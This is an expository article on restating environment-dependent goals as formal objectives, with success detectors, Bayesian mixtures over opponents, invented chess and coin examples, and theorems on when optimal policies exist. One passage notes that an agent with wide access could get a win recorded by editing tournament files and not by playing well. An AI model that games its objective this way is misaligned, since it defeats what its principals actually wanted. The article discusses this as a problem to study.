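# Restating "win this game" as a formal objective with a success detector and a prior over environments

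## Goals fixed by mathematics and goals that depend on the environment

An environment-dependent goal is one whose best action depends on facts about the world, or about an opponent, that the goal does not specify. The usual example is "win this game", because a move that beats one player may lose to another. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, has a standard way to restate such a goal as a formal objective. One defines a test for success, assigns probabilities to the environments one might be facing, updates those probabilities with each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected success. This requires a little game theory, a little probability, and a clear view of which goals call for the procedure.

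If the goal is to find a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051, the only correct answers are 83 and 97. Arithmetic determines these answers before the search starts, so they are the same for a person with a pencil as for a faster computer. Anyone can check 83 with a single division.

If the goal is to win the next round of rock-paper-scissors, paper is the right answer when the other player throws rock and the wrong one when they throw scissors. A referee could score the round as easily as a teacher could mark the factoring problem, so the meaning of "win" is clear. But while the verdict in factoring depends only on the answer, the verdict in the game also depends on the other player's throw, which the player doesn't control.

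Researchers disagree about whether "winning" is one goal or a way of producing many goals, one for each opponent. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. The test for success is the same for every opponent while the best action changes, and the formal restatement separates the two under either description.

### Three goals that all pass for winning at chess

The strictest goal in chess is sound play, which means choosing a move that holds up against every possible reply. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave this an exact meaning in 1913. According to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, he wanted to know whether one can determine the value of any position and the best move in it. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) explains that he considered games with two players whose interests are strictly opposed, no element of chance, and finitely many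 positions. For a given position, he considered the set of all move sequences by which White wins however Black plays. If this set is not empty, White can force a win. If it is empty, the next set to consider contains the sequences by which White can put off losing forever, which amounts to a draw. If that set is also empty, Black can force a win.

About fifteen years later, the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár stated the general result that every position is a win for one side, a win for the other, or a draw, and that the tactic that secures this outcome "depends only on the game S", where S is the positions and the legal moves between them. The soundness of a chess move is therefore a mathematical fact, like the fact that 83 divides 8,051.

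The rules of chess fix the value of the opening position, even though nobody has worked it out. Working backward from every possible ending would mean going through something like 10^120 variations, so *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed a scoring formula that only estimates how good a position is. Databases now give exact values for all non-trivial endings with up to seven pieces on the board.

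Sound play still leaves many choices open. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally sound, and in a lost position all moves are equally lost. If the opening position is a draw, which nobody has proved, then many openings may be equally sound, and nothing in the rules favors one of them against a tired or nervous opponent. Minimax, the cautious policy of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best, doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on who is playing either. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Zermelo and Kalmár never asked how a player should behave to get a good result, and it was John von Neumann who asked that question in 1928.

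Beating a particular opponent is a different goal, as the 2026 world championship match shows. By round 9 the champion, Gukesh D, trailed Javokhir Sindarov by two points with few games left. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes how Gukesh met Sindarov's 1. e4 with 1... g6, the Modern Defense, which is very rare in world championship matches, hoping to create winning chances. The match score had changed what counted as success, since a draw was now not much better than a loss. The value of a messy position depended on whether Sindarov would mishandle it, and in the game both players did. Gukesh had a slight edge around move 13, then twice came close to a lost position, and drew because Sindarov blundered on move 32, when both were desperately short of time. One drawn game is hardly evidence on whether 1... g6 was a good choice, but as far as anyone knows it is no sounder than a quieter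 defence, so soundness was not a reason to prefer it.

Sound play and beating the opponent can also conflict. A trap that loses a drawn position against the correct reply is unsound, but it may be the best move against an opponent who will almost certainly miss that reply.

Another goal is to get somebody in the physical world to record a win. Good chess is one way to do this. The opponent might also miss a flight and forfeit, the arbiter might write down the wrong result, or someone might edit the tournament's files. A program that can only make legal moves can do little to exploit the difference between beating the opponent and getting a win on record, but a person or a program with wider access can. What it means to optimise a realistic goal like this in a physical environment is an open conceptual problem, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising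 good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they act on.

### Can anyone write down a goal about the real world?

mlogan pressed this point in a LessWrong post titled *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* The post opens with a stock cautionary tale in which somebody builds a superintelligent machine and gives it a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) equal to 1 if the owner has coffee and 0 otherwise. Things go terribly wrong because this was not what the owner wanted. mlogan objects that the tale never explains how anybody wrote that function, since it isn't obvious that "having coffee" has a formal definition at all.

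mlogan goes through the ways one might try. A designer could define having coffee by the location and properties of atoms, but mlogan does not see how to begin on a definition that isn't plainly stupid, and compares the attempt to recognising cats by a formal definition over pixels. Anyone who had such a definition would not need the AI. A trainer could instead tell the machine after each attempt whether the coffee has arrived. That might work, but then nobody has specified the function in advance, which was the question.

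Stating the request in English or a formal language works only if the machine already turns statements into utility functions and maximises them, and that disposition seems harder to specify than coffee. The last resort is to cite humans, who seem able to pursue a simple goal slavishly. mlogan replies that a person who tried would have to either formalise the goal, which is the original problem, or rely on an intuitive sense of what having coffee is.

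The post allows one exception, for goals about formal systems, which are easy to specify. Its examples are "be as good at Go as possible", the same goal for chess, and "find a proof of the Goldbach conjecture" (the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). mlogan adds that a superintelligence with such a goal might conceivably turn all available matter into a computer. The test for success would still be clear in that case, and the worry would be about what the machine does to meet it.

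One reply agreed with mlogan and attributed most of the difficulty of aligning AI with human wishes to this step. Another brought up AlphaGo, the Go program, which finds winning moves although it probably has no idea what Go is or what winning means. mlogan answered that Go is a formal system, so the example falls under the exception. A later essay, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), supports mlogan's view. It argues that the textbook picture of an agent with a built-in utility function implicitly assumes a "utility oracle" that can score arbitrary states of the world, and that building one is extremely difficult or impossible once the goal and the environment are complex enough.

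mlogan argues that each route either changes the subject or assumes what it was supposed to supply. This is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof of impossibility, and people have still attempted to define real-world goals. In chess, sound play and beating the opponent are both formal goals, because a short program can read a list of moves and report whether it ends in checkmate. Getting a win recorded is a real-world goal, like getting the coffee.

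Although a human opponent is part of the physical world, the player needs only a rule that gives the probability of each reply after each sequence of moves, not a theory of the opponent's neurons. Such a rule is a formal object, though a very large one.

### Environment, history, policy and success detector

Legg and Hutter (2007) formalize this picture in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment answers the agent's actions with observations, and is formally a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation, given everything that has happened so far. Both an opponent and a slot machine count as environments, because the definition doesn't depend on how the environment works inside.

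The history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. For White, 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 is a history with three entries: an action, an observation and another action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. A plan such as "play e4, then Nf3, then d4" may fail at the first awkward reply, whereas a policy covers every reply Black could make.

A success detector is a function that scores a history by whether, or how fully, it counts as success. For chess, it might give 1 to any history that ends in a win and 0 to the rest, or give half a point for a draw. Gukesh in round 9 would have had reason to score a draw well below half a point. Some success detectors also take the environment's hidden state as input, such as the cards in an opponent's hand.

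In Legg and Hutter's framework, by contrast, the environment sends a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. They decided against building the goal into the agent in advance because that would limit each agent to a single goal, and they wanted a framework for testing agents on all sorts of tasks. "Win this game" requires only one goal, so the designer can write the test for success beforehand.

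### Belief, evidence and expected value

The player still does not know which environment is on the other side of the board, so probability here represents degree of belief. A 25% probability that the opponent is a beginner measures how strongly the player should believe this given what they know, not how often the opponent is a beginner.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed each round and the player guesses the number of heads before they settle. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The best guess is always 1 if the coins are fair, but it may be 0 or 2 if they are heavily biased, so a sensible player who sees enough lopsided tosses will change strategy.

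Suppose either both coins are fair or each lands heads 80% of the time. Before the first toss, the player assigns probability 0.75 to fair coins and 0.25 to biased ones, and these probabilities are the prior. The expected value of a guess is its average payoff, with each possibility weighted by its probability. Guessing 1 pays off half the time with fair coins and 32% of the time with biased ones, so its expected value is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.32, or about 46 cents. The expected value of guessing 2 is about 35 cents, so the player guesses 1.

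Both coins come up heads. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, known as the posterior: multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. For biased coins the product is 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, and for fair coins it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. After rescaling, the probability of biased coins has gone up from 0.25 to 0.46. (A toss with one head would have lowered it to 0.18.)

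| Guess | Payoff if fair | Payoff if biased | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | $0.25 | $0.04 | $0.198 | $0.153 |
| 1 head | $0.50 | $0.32 | $0.455 | $0.417 |
| 2 heads | $0.25 | $0.64 | $0.348 | $0.430 |

The best guess is now 2, by a little over a cent, even though the coins are still more likely to be fair (54%). A player who acted as if the most likely hypothesis were true would keep guessing 1. But expected value depends on the size of the gain as well as its probability, and guessing 2 gains more if the coins are biased (32 cents) than it loses if they are fair (25 cents). With these payoffs, 2 becomes the better guess once the probability of bias passes about 44%.

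The coins land the same way whatever the player guesses, so the player can work out the best guess one round at a time. Chess is harder in this respect because the opponent responds to the player's moves. A quiet move and a sharp one lead to different replies and reveal different things about the opponent, so the player has to compare whole policies, not just single moves.

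## The construction step by step, with a worked chess example

To compare whole policies, a player needs a test for success, a list of possible opponents, and a weight for each opponent. The remaining work is arithmetic, but most games require more of it than anyone could carry out.

### The parts

Suppose the game lasts m rounds. A complete history then has the form a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ, where each a is an action and each o is an observation. Real games vary in length, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) pads the shorter ones with dummy moves so that m is the same for every game.

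The success detector D gives every complete history a score from 0 to 1. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines a reward function as a map from complete histories to numbers. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses the same range as D, but also scores unfinished histories and gives less weight to later ones.

Hutter's agents add up a reward from each round instead. In chess the only reward might be a 1 at the end of a won game. Hutter points out that an agent maximising only its next reward would play very badly, even if the rewards counted pieces along the way. The player has to look ahead to the end of the game under either convention. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function on the whole history, partly because people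 who want an AI system to share their goals may want to specify the goal themselves. A detector defined on the history still scores only what the player does and sees, an objection raised in the LessWrong post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*. A detector that also reads the environment's hidden state needs a further average over the states the environment might be in.

The next step is to model the possible opponents as environments. An environment e assigns probability e(o | h, a) to observation o after history h and action a. Multiplying these probabilities along a history h gives e(h), the probability that e would produce all the observations in h in response to the actions in h. The player's moves add no factor to the product because the player chose them, so they are not evidence about who the opponent is.

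The environment class is the set of environments that the player takes seriously, and each gets a positive prior weight w(e), with the weights adding up to 1. Averaging over the class gives the mixture environment M:

M(h) = Σ w(e) × e(h), summed over every e in the class

Bayes' rule, which raised the probability of biased coins from 0.25 to 0.46, then gives the posterior weight of each environment:

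w(e | h) = w(e) × e(h) / M(h)

An environment outside the class has weight zero and keeps it whatever happens.

The mixture also gives a probability to the next observation. Dividing M's probability for the history with one more action and observation by its probability for the history so far gives

M(o | h, a) = Σ w(e | h) × e(o | h, a)

so the mixture predicts each reply by averaging the opponents' predictions, using their current posterior weights. Armstrong and colleagues note that the prior thereby defines an environment of its own. M gives a probability to every observation after every history and action, which is all that the definition of an environment requires. A player who was unsure which of several opponents they faced can now treat the game as one against a single opponent, M, whose behaviour they know completely.

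### One formula for the best action

Against a known environment, the player can work backward from the end of the game. The value V of a complete history is its score. The value of an unfinished history is the value of the best available action, averaged over the replies to it:

V(h) = D(h), if h is complete

V(h) = max over a of Σ over o of M(o | h, a) × V(hao), if it is not

Here hao is the history h with one more action and observation on the end. Writing this out in full from round k gives an alternating chain, in which the player chooses the aₖ that achieves the first maximum:

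max over aₖ, Σ over oₖ, max over aₖ₊₁, Σ over oₖ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over oₘ, of M(oₖ…oₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ) × D(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ)

Hutter gives the same formula with a sum of rewards in place of D. Each Σ averages over something the player does not control, and each max is a decision the player makes after seeing everything to its left.

The formula contains D, the history so far, and M, which comes entirely from the environment class and the prior weights. The actual opponent does not appear in it and affects only which observations the player receives. Once the player has specified D, the class and the weights, the history determines the best next move, so two players with the same inputs and the same history must agree on it, apart from ties.

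However, they may not be able to find it. Hutter points out that the calculation is finite if the possible actions, observations and number of rounds are finite, and if a program can compute the environment's probabilities. For chess, though, the calculation covers the same roughly 10^120 variations that stopped Shannon from solving the game by brute force. The problem gets harder when the class includes every computable environment, as it does for Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the main difficulty with AIXI is that nothing can compute it.

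### An invented chess position

The following position and its numbers are invented. White is to move in a position that is a draw with best play. The opponent is a perfect player, a club player or a beginner, and White can set one of two traps. The game is still a draw if trap X fails, but White loses if trap Y fails. White can also make a quiet move first, and Black may or may not find the strong reply to it.

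| Opponent | Prior | X wins | Y wins | Finds the strong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Club player | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Beginner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose first that only a win counts. The probability that X wins is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.36. For Y it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.54. So Y is the better choice, even though it loses by force against correct play.

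Now suppose White makes the quiet move, which keeps the draw and leaves both traps available, and Black finds the strong reply. The three types of opponent had probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2 of playing it. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.20, 0.18 and 0.10, which add up to 0.48. Dividing each by 0.48 gives the posterior:

- perfect player: 10/24, or about 0.42
- club player: 9/24, or about 0.38
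- beginner: 5/24, or about 0.21

The probability of winning with X is now 9/24 × 0.2 + 5/24 × 0.6 = 0.20, and with Y it is 9/24 × 0.3 + 5/24 × 0.9 = 0.30. Both probabilities have dropped by four ninths, but Y's is still higher, so a player who cares only about winning should play Y as before.

The 0.48 is the mixture's probability for the strong reply, although no opponent on the list plays it 48% of the time. It combines White's ignorance of who Black is with real randomness in how club players and beginners choose their moves. Hutter allows both sorts of probability, and the distinction makes no difference for a single reply. It matters over several replies because seeing Black's moves reduces only the ignorance. If Black found the strong reply and later had a second chance of the same difficulty, the mixture's probability that Black would take it would be 10/24 × 1 + 9/24 × 0.6 + 5/24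 × 0.2, or about 0.68, whereas the probability of heads for a coin known to land heads 48% of the time would stay at 0.48. The player needs no separate learning rule, because M's predictions already depend on the history.

So far, the detector has scored a draw the same as a loss. A player in Gukesh's situation in round 9 might score a draw at 0.2 instead. Before the strong reply, Y is still worth 0.54, since it never leads to a draw. X is worth 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.488, so Y is the better choice. After the strong reply, Y is worth 0.30 and X is worth 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.36, so X becomes the better choice.

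| | Before the strong reply | After the strong reply |
|---|---|---|
| X, only wins count | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Y, only wins count | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| X, draw scores 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.36 |
| Y, draw scores 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The flip depends on both the evidence and the detector. Y is better before the strong reply if a draw scores less than about 0.28, but afterwards only if a draw scores less than 0.125. A score of 0.2 lies between these thresholds, so the strong reply changes the decision. With the ordinary half point for a draw, White should prefer X from the start.

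In a real game White would have to estimate these numbers, and there is some work on how to do so. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* addresses how a player with a database of perfect endgame play can best press a fallible defender in a drawn position. It defines a spectrum of model players with set levels of competence, which could serve as an environment class. In *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan estimate the skill of chess players from their moves rather than their results, using large sets of games by players of widely differing ratings. This is the posterior step above, with real moves in place of the invented strong reply.

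### Minimax in the same position

A player who distrusts these probabilities could use minimax, which replaces every average over replies in the formula with the worst reply. The chain then alternates between max and min and needs no weights. The worst result of Y is a loss, which scores 0, and the worst result of X is a draw, which scores 0.2. White would therefore reject Y, even if 99% sure of facing the beginner.

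Minimax also ranks X equal to a quiet move that leads nowhere, because the worst result of each is a draw. Yet X wins three games in five against a beginner and does no worse than the quiet move against anyone else. A tie-breaking rule could favour a move that does at least as well against every opponent on the list and better against some. This rule would pick X here without any probabilities, but it needs the list, which minimax was supposed to do without. It also can't decide between two safe traps when one works better on club players and the other works better on beginners.

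Minimax guarantees a minimum score against any opponent. Y scores nothing against the perfect player, so White would regret choosing it after overestimating the chance of facing a beginner. Hutter shows that maximising expected success produces minimax play when the environment is a perfect player and the agent knows this. He adds that minimax is optimal only if both sides play rationally. If the opponent makes errors and the player can discover them from past moves, the player can do better by departing from minimax.

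*The Learning Approach to Games* (İşeri and Bayraktar, 2026) makes a similar point with a thought experiment about rock-paper-scissors. A player who can choose throws perfectly at random faces ten opponents in a tournament. Nobody can exploit this player, but the player is very unlikely to win the tournament, because random throws don't take advantage of the opponents' habits. The arithmetic of the game supports this, since a random thrower breaks even on average against every opponent, good or bad.

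### Looking before guessing

The quiet move in the chess example gave White information about Black. A player who maximises expected success can choose such moves without an added bonus for learning, and a smaller invented game shows why.

A coin is in somebody's left or right hand, with probability 0.5 each. In the first of two rounds, the player either looks or waits. In the second, the player guesses which hand holds the coin. The detector gives 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for looking.

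If the player waits, either guess succeeds with probability 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.5. If the player looks, they see the coin on the left or on the right, each with probability 0.5. If they see it on the left, the posterior probability of "left" is 1, so guessing "left" is worth 1, and the same goes for the right. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the player looks.

The gain comes from placing the second max to the right of the first Σ, so that the player chooses the guess after seeing the observation. If both maxima came first, the player would have to commit to a guess before looking, and looking would be worth 0.5 like everything else. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their causal models, has the same structure. In it, an action's value is its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of choosing again tomorrow with updated beliefs.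 The max in the second term expresses the assumption that the agent will make the best use of what it learns.

The formula also accounts for the drawbacks of gathering information. Suppose a referee catches and disqualifies 60% of players who look. Looking is then worth 0.4, and the player does better to guess without looking.

In the chess position, the quiet move works like the look. Suppose again that a draw scores 0.2, and that delaying either trap by a move makes it neither better nor worse. With probability 0.48 Black finds the strong reply, and White plays X for an expected score of 0.36. With probability 0.52 Black misses it, which rules out the perfect player and raises the probability of a beginner to about 0.77. White then plays Y for an expected score of 0.76. The quiet move is worth 0.48 × 0.36 + 0.52 × 0.76, or about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for playing Y at once. This advantage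 is small enough that White should play Y immediately if, whichever opponent White faces, there is more than about an 8% chance that the reply to the quiet move would spoil both traps and leave a plain draw.

If only wins count, however, the quiet move is worth 0.54, the same as Y. White learns just as much about Black as before, but plays Y whatever the reply, so the information is useless. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimal exploration as reducing only the uncertainty that matters for expected future returns.

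Delay can also help a player take advantage of an opponent's weakness. In *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) point out that it is not always best to exploit a weakness immediately, since doing so reveals it to the opponent and may prevent a bigger gain later. They add that the only way to judge the value of an opponent model's information is by how well the player does with it, but many studies measure the accuracy of the predictions instead. The formula accounts for the benefit of waiting if the environments in the class include opponents who change their play after a weakness has been exploited.

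### Where the construction came from

Control engineers had a version of this before game theorists did. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) considered how to control a physical system whose behaviour is not fully known. They distinguished systems that respond in a fixed way, systems that respond at random with known probabilities, and systems whose probabilities are fixed but unknown. For the third kind, they assumed a prior estimate of the probabilities and a rule for revising it, and proposed treating the estimate "as the actual distribution" until more information came in. The chess construction takes the same step when it replaces the opponent with the mixture.

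They also expanded the idea of a state to include both the system's physical condition and an "information pattern", meaning the controller's current beliefs about how the system responds. A controller should keep track of both. They then wrote a recursive equation for the best expected result from each pair of condition and beliefs, which averages over the outcomes of each decision and then takes the maximum over decisions. They stressed that deciding stage by stage is very different from fixing all the decisions at the start.

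Beliefs are awkward to tabulate, and Bellman and Kalaba admitted that the general equation was no use for computation. Their worked example avoids this problem. At each step a random push of either 0 or 1 disturbs the system, and the controller does not know the probability of a 1. The controller's beliefs depend only on the original prior and on how many 1s and 0s have occurred so far, so it can decide using three numbers, the system's current position and the two counts.

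In game theory, the unknown is another person with beliefs of their own. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

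Harsanyi's solution was to give each player a "type", which covers everything private to that player, such as costs, resources and information. Before play begins, an imaginary lottery draws the types. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities. This turns a game whose rules the players don't fully know into one whose rules they all know, but in which some chance events are hidden. Harsanyi assumes that each player then maximises expected payoff given their beliefs about whatever they don't know, and he calls this assumption the Bayesian hypothesis.

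The perfect player, the club player and the beginner are types in roughly this sense, and the prior 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 is the lottery. But Harsanyi's types have payoffs and beliefs, and they choose their own strategies. He acknowledged that his conversion still needs a theory of what rational players would do in the converted game. The chess example doesn't need such a theory because it gives each type fixed probabilities for its moves. Harsanyi's method also works best when a single lottery can account for every player's beliefs. He shows in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) that this lottery is essentially unique when it exists, but he recognises that some games have no such lottery.

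The version now standard in machine learning is the Bayes-adaptive decision process. It starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, but the agent doesn't know those probabilities. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) traces the formulation to work by Martin in 1967 and Duff in 2002. The agent combines the ordinary state with its posterior over the unknown probabilities, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this pair the "hyperstate". In chess, the hyperstate would be the position together with White's beliefs about Black. The hyperstate is the same device as Bellman and Kalaba's information pattern.

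Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) explain in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the agent does not know how the original process behaves but does know how the enlarged one behaves, so ordinary planning methods can in principle solve the enlarged one. Solving it exactly is impractical, so they developed an approximation. Their program repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and simulates the future in it, gradually favouring the actions that have done well on average. They prove that with enough simulations its choices converge on the ones that maximise expected reward under the prior.

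Guez and colleagues also compared their program with others that handle exploration differently, including one that plans with average probabilities and adds a bonus for trying things it has rarely tried. On a standard maze problem, their program collected an average reward of 965, against 185 for the program with the bonus. On a simpler problem with two loops to choose between, the scores were almost equal, at 388 and 386. The maze result covers only one bonus formula on one problem, so it does not show that bonuses are a bad idea in general. But they argue, plausibly, that such differences arise because detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus, while their program uses it directly.

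### Expected success and the actual opponent

The restatement makes the problem well defined by changing the goal. White originally wanted to beat the person across the board, but the new goal is to maximise expected success over three possible opponents, weighted by White's prior. At most one of them is the actual opponent. Nashed and Zilberstein similarly distinguish a strategy that is best against one initially unknown opponent from one that is best in expectation over all possible opponents.

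In the chess example, White can compare the policies against each opponent separately. The scores below again count a draw as 0.2.

| Policy | Perfect player | Club player | Beginner | Expected under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle for a draw | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Play X at once | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Play Y at once | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Quiet move, then X or Y depending on the reply | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
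| Know the opponent and choose accordingly | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The quiet move has the highest expected success of any policy open to White, even though some other policy does at least as well against each possible opponent. Playing X immediately is better against a club player, playing Y immediately is better against a beginner, and against a perfect player the quiet move only ties with X and with settling for a draw. White can't take advantage of this, because the better policy depends on who Black is.

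The last row is out of White's reach for the same reason. Guez and colleagues note that an agent working from its beliefs can't expect to do better than one that knows the true environment, and matches it only in special cases, such as when the prior was certain of the truth. The gap between 0.54 and 0.60 is how much White loses by playing Y at once without knowing the environment, and the quiet move recovers about half of it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same shortfall in learning programs. Early on, even an agent that explores optimally usually scores below one that knew the environment from the start, because exploring takes time.

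Harsanyi suggested that one could picture the players as drawn at random from a population that mixes the different types. In those terms, White would average about 0.57 over many games against opponents who were 20% perfect players, 30% club players and 50% beginners. This figure is not a forecast of how White will do, because the actual opponents may be a different mix. At a tournament full of club players, White would average 0.34 and would have done slightly better by setting trap X every time.

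## Proofs about which success conditions give a usable objective

In the chess example, White always had a best policy. A game with a fixed number of rounds and finitely many moves and replies has finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one of them gets the highest score, whichever success detector is used. Some goals have no last round, such as keeping a machine running or eventually finding a proof. The player then has infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one, even when the test for success is clear.

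### Waiting one step longer

In a small example from Wyeth and Hutter, the player either waits or acts at each step. Acting for the first time at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and nothing else gives any reward. The reward is therefore 0.5 for first acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100.

The player knows this environment completely, so more evidence would not help. Acting at step t + 1 is always better than acting at step t, so no policy is best. Choosing the step at random doesn't help either, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1, and acting at some later fixed step gives more than that average. A player who keeps waiting as long as one more step would improve the result waits forever and gets 0.

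Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. The first n steps of an infinite history leave a range of possible final scores, from the worst continuation to the best. A utility function is continuous if, for every history, the width of this range shrinks to zero as n grows. In the example, a player who has waited n steps may still end up with 0 or with almost 1, however large n is, so the range never shrinks.

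They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function, given finitely many actions and observations. The proof relies on compactness. Roughly, it starts with a sequence of policies whose expected scores approach the highest possible limit. Because there are finitely many first moves, infinitely many of these policies share one. Infinitely many of those also agree on how to answer each possible first observation, and so on. The moves they agree on make up a single policy, which matches some members of the sequence for any given number of steps. Continuity ensures that the steps after a large enough number hardly matter, so this policy's expected score reaches the limit.

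Discounting can restore continuity. If every step multiplies the payoff by 0.9, acting at step t is worth 0.9^t × (1 − 1/t). This equals 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the player should act at step 4.

A detector that gives only 1 or 0 can have the same problem. Suppose the player gets a single attempt, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t at step t. The goal "succeed eventually" then has no best policy, because a later attempt is always more likely to work. If the goal is instead "succeed within 100 steps", the best policy is to try at step 100. The deadline makes the detector continuous, because the first 100 steps always determine its output.

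Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist, and many goals without a deadline have one in the environments people care about. A designer may also accept a policy that falls short of the limit by 0.01, in which case acting at step 100 is enough.

### Scores with no upper limit

If a success detector outputs values from 0 to 1, the expected success is also between 0 and 1. For a goal such as "collect as many points as possible", the score may have no maximum, and then its expected value may not exist.

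de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered a player whose environment class includes every computable environment. If a program can find observations that guarantee as much utility as anyone asks for, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility instead has no lower limit in the same sense, the expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If it has neither limit, the expected utility must be undefined.

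The expected score can be infinite. For example, if environment k has prior weight 1/2^k and awards 2^k points, each environment adds 1 to the total. Weights that shrink faster don't solve the problem under de Blanc's assumption that a program can compute a lower bound on each environment's weight. Short programs can define numbers that outgrow any computable function, so infinitely many environments award more than enough points to make up for their small weights.

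Evidence can't rule out all of these environments, because some of them match everything the player has seen so far and only start giving reward afterward. They give that reward whatever the player does, so they add the same infinite amount to every policy's value, and the objective can't rank the policies.

de Blanc thought the most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on the player's perceptions, which is like caring about how one's family appears rather than about the family. For the restatement, the easiest remedy is to keep the detector's scores between fixed limits. Wyeth and Hutter's condition already does this, since a continuous function on histories with finitely many actions and observations is always bounded.

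### Environments that stop predicting

An expected score also requires probabilities that add up to 1. In agents like AIXI, the environments are programs, and a program may run forever without producing its next prediction. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. If such programs have 10% of the posterior weight, the mixture's probabilities for the next observation add up to only 0.9.

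Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing 10%. In the first, it is the probability that the history ends there, which earlier writers have called the agent's death, and the designer has to decide what value to assign to a history that stops early. In the second, it represents ignorance about what comes next, and the player assumes the worst continuation.

The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1 each round and a risky action earns 2, but after each risky action half of the remaining probability goes missing. The reward in round t is multiplied by 1/2^t.

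| Policy | Missing probability read as death | Missing probability read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the missing probability means death, the risky player usually loses most of the future rewards. If it means ignorance, the risky player still gets at least 1 per round, the lowest reward in the example, and so ends up with at least 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 more than the safe player.

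The readings agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does. This is the usual setting for AIXI, so nobody using the standard definition had to choose between the readings. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to the chance of death. The ignorance reading also makes the value easier to approximate by computer, although they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A designer could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

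### A success the player never sees

So far the player could have worked out the score from the history. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study players who cannot. At every step, the environment sends the player an observation and also produces a hidden signal that indicates whether success has just occurred. The player tries to maximise the probability of at least one success but never receives the signal. For example, someone firing flares from a lifeboat may not know whether a ship has already seen one and sent for help.

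In their example, the first step leads to one of two situations that look the same to the player. With probability 0.9, the player succeeds and enters situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, the player fails and enters situation Y, where only action B brings success.

| Second action | Chance of a success from now on | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
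| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

The player should choose B, as if success had not yet occurred, because the second action matters only in Y. The player is probably in X, so A is the better way to get another success, but another success has no value.

McGregor and colleagues prove in general that if a policy is optimal at the start, what remains of it is optimal at every later step for an updated environment. The update uses the player's actions and observations, and the assumption that the player hasn't succeeded yet, even though the player doesn't know this and it may be false. They call this "value-laden filtering" because the goal affects the update.

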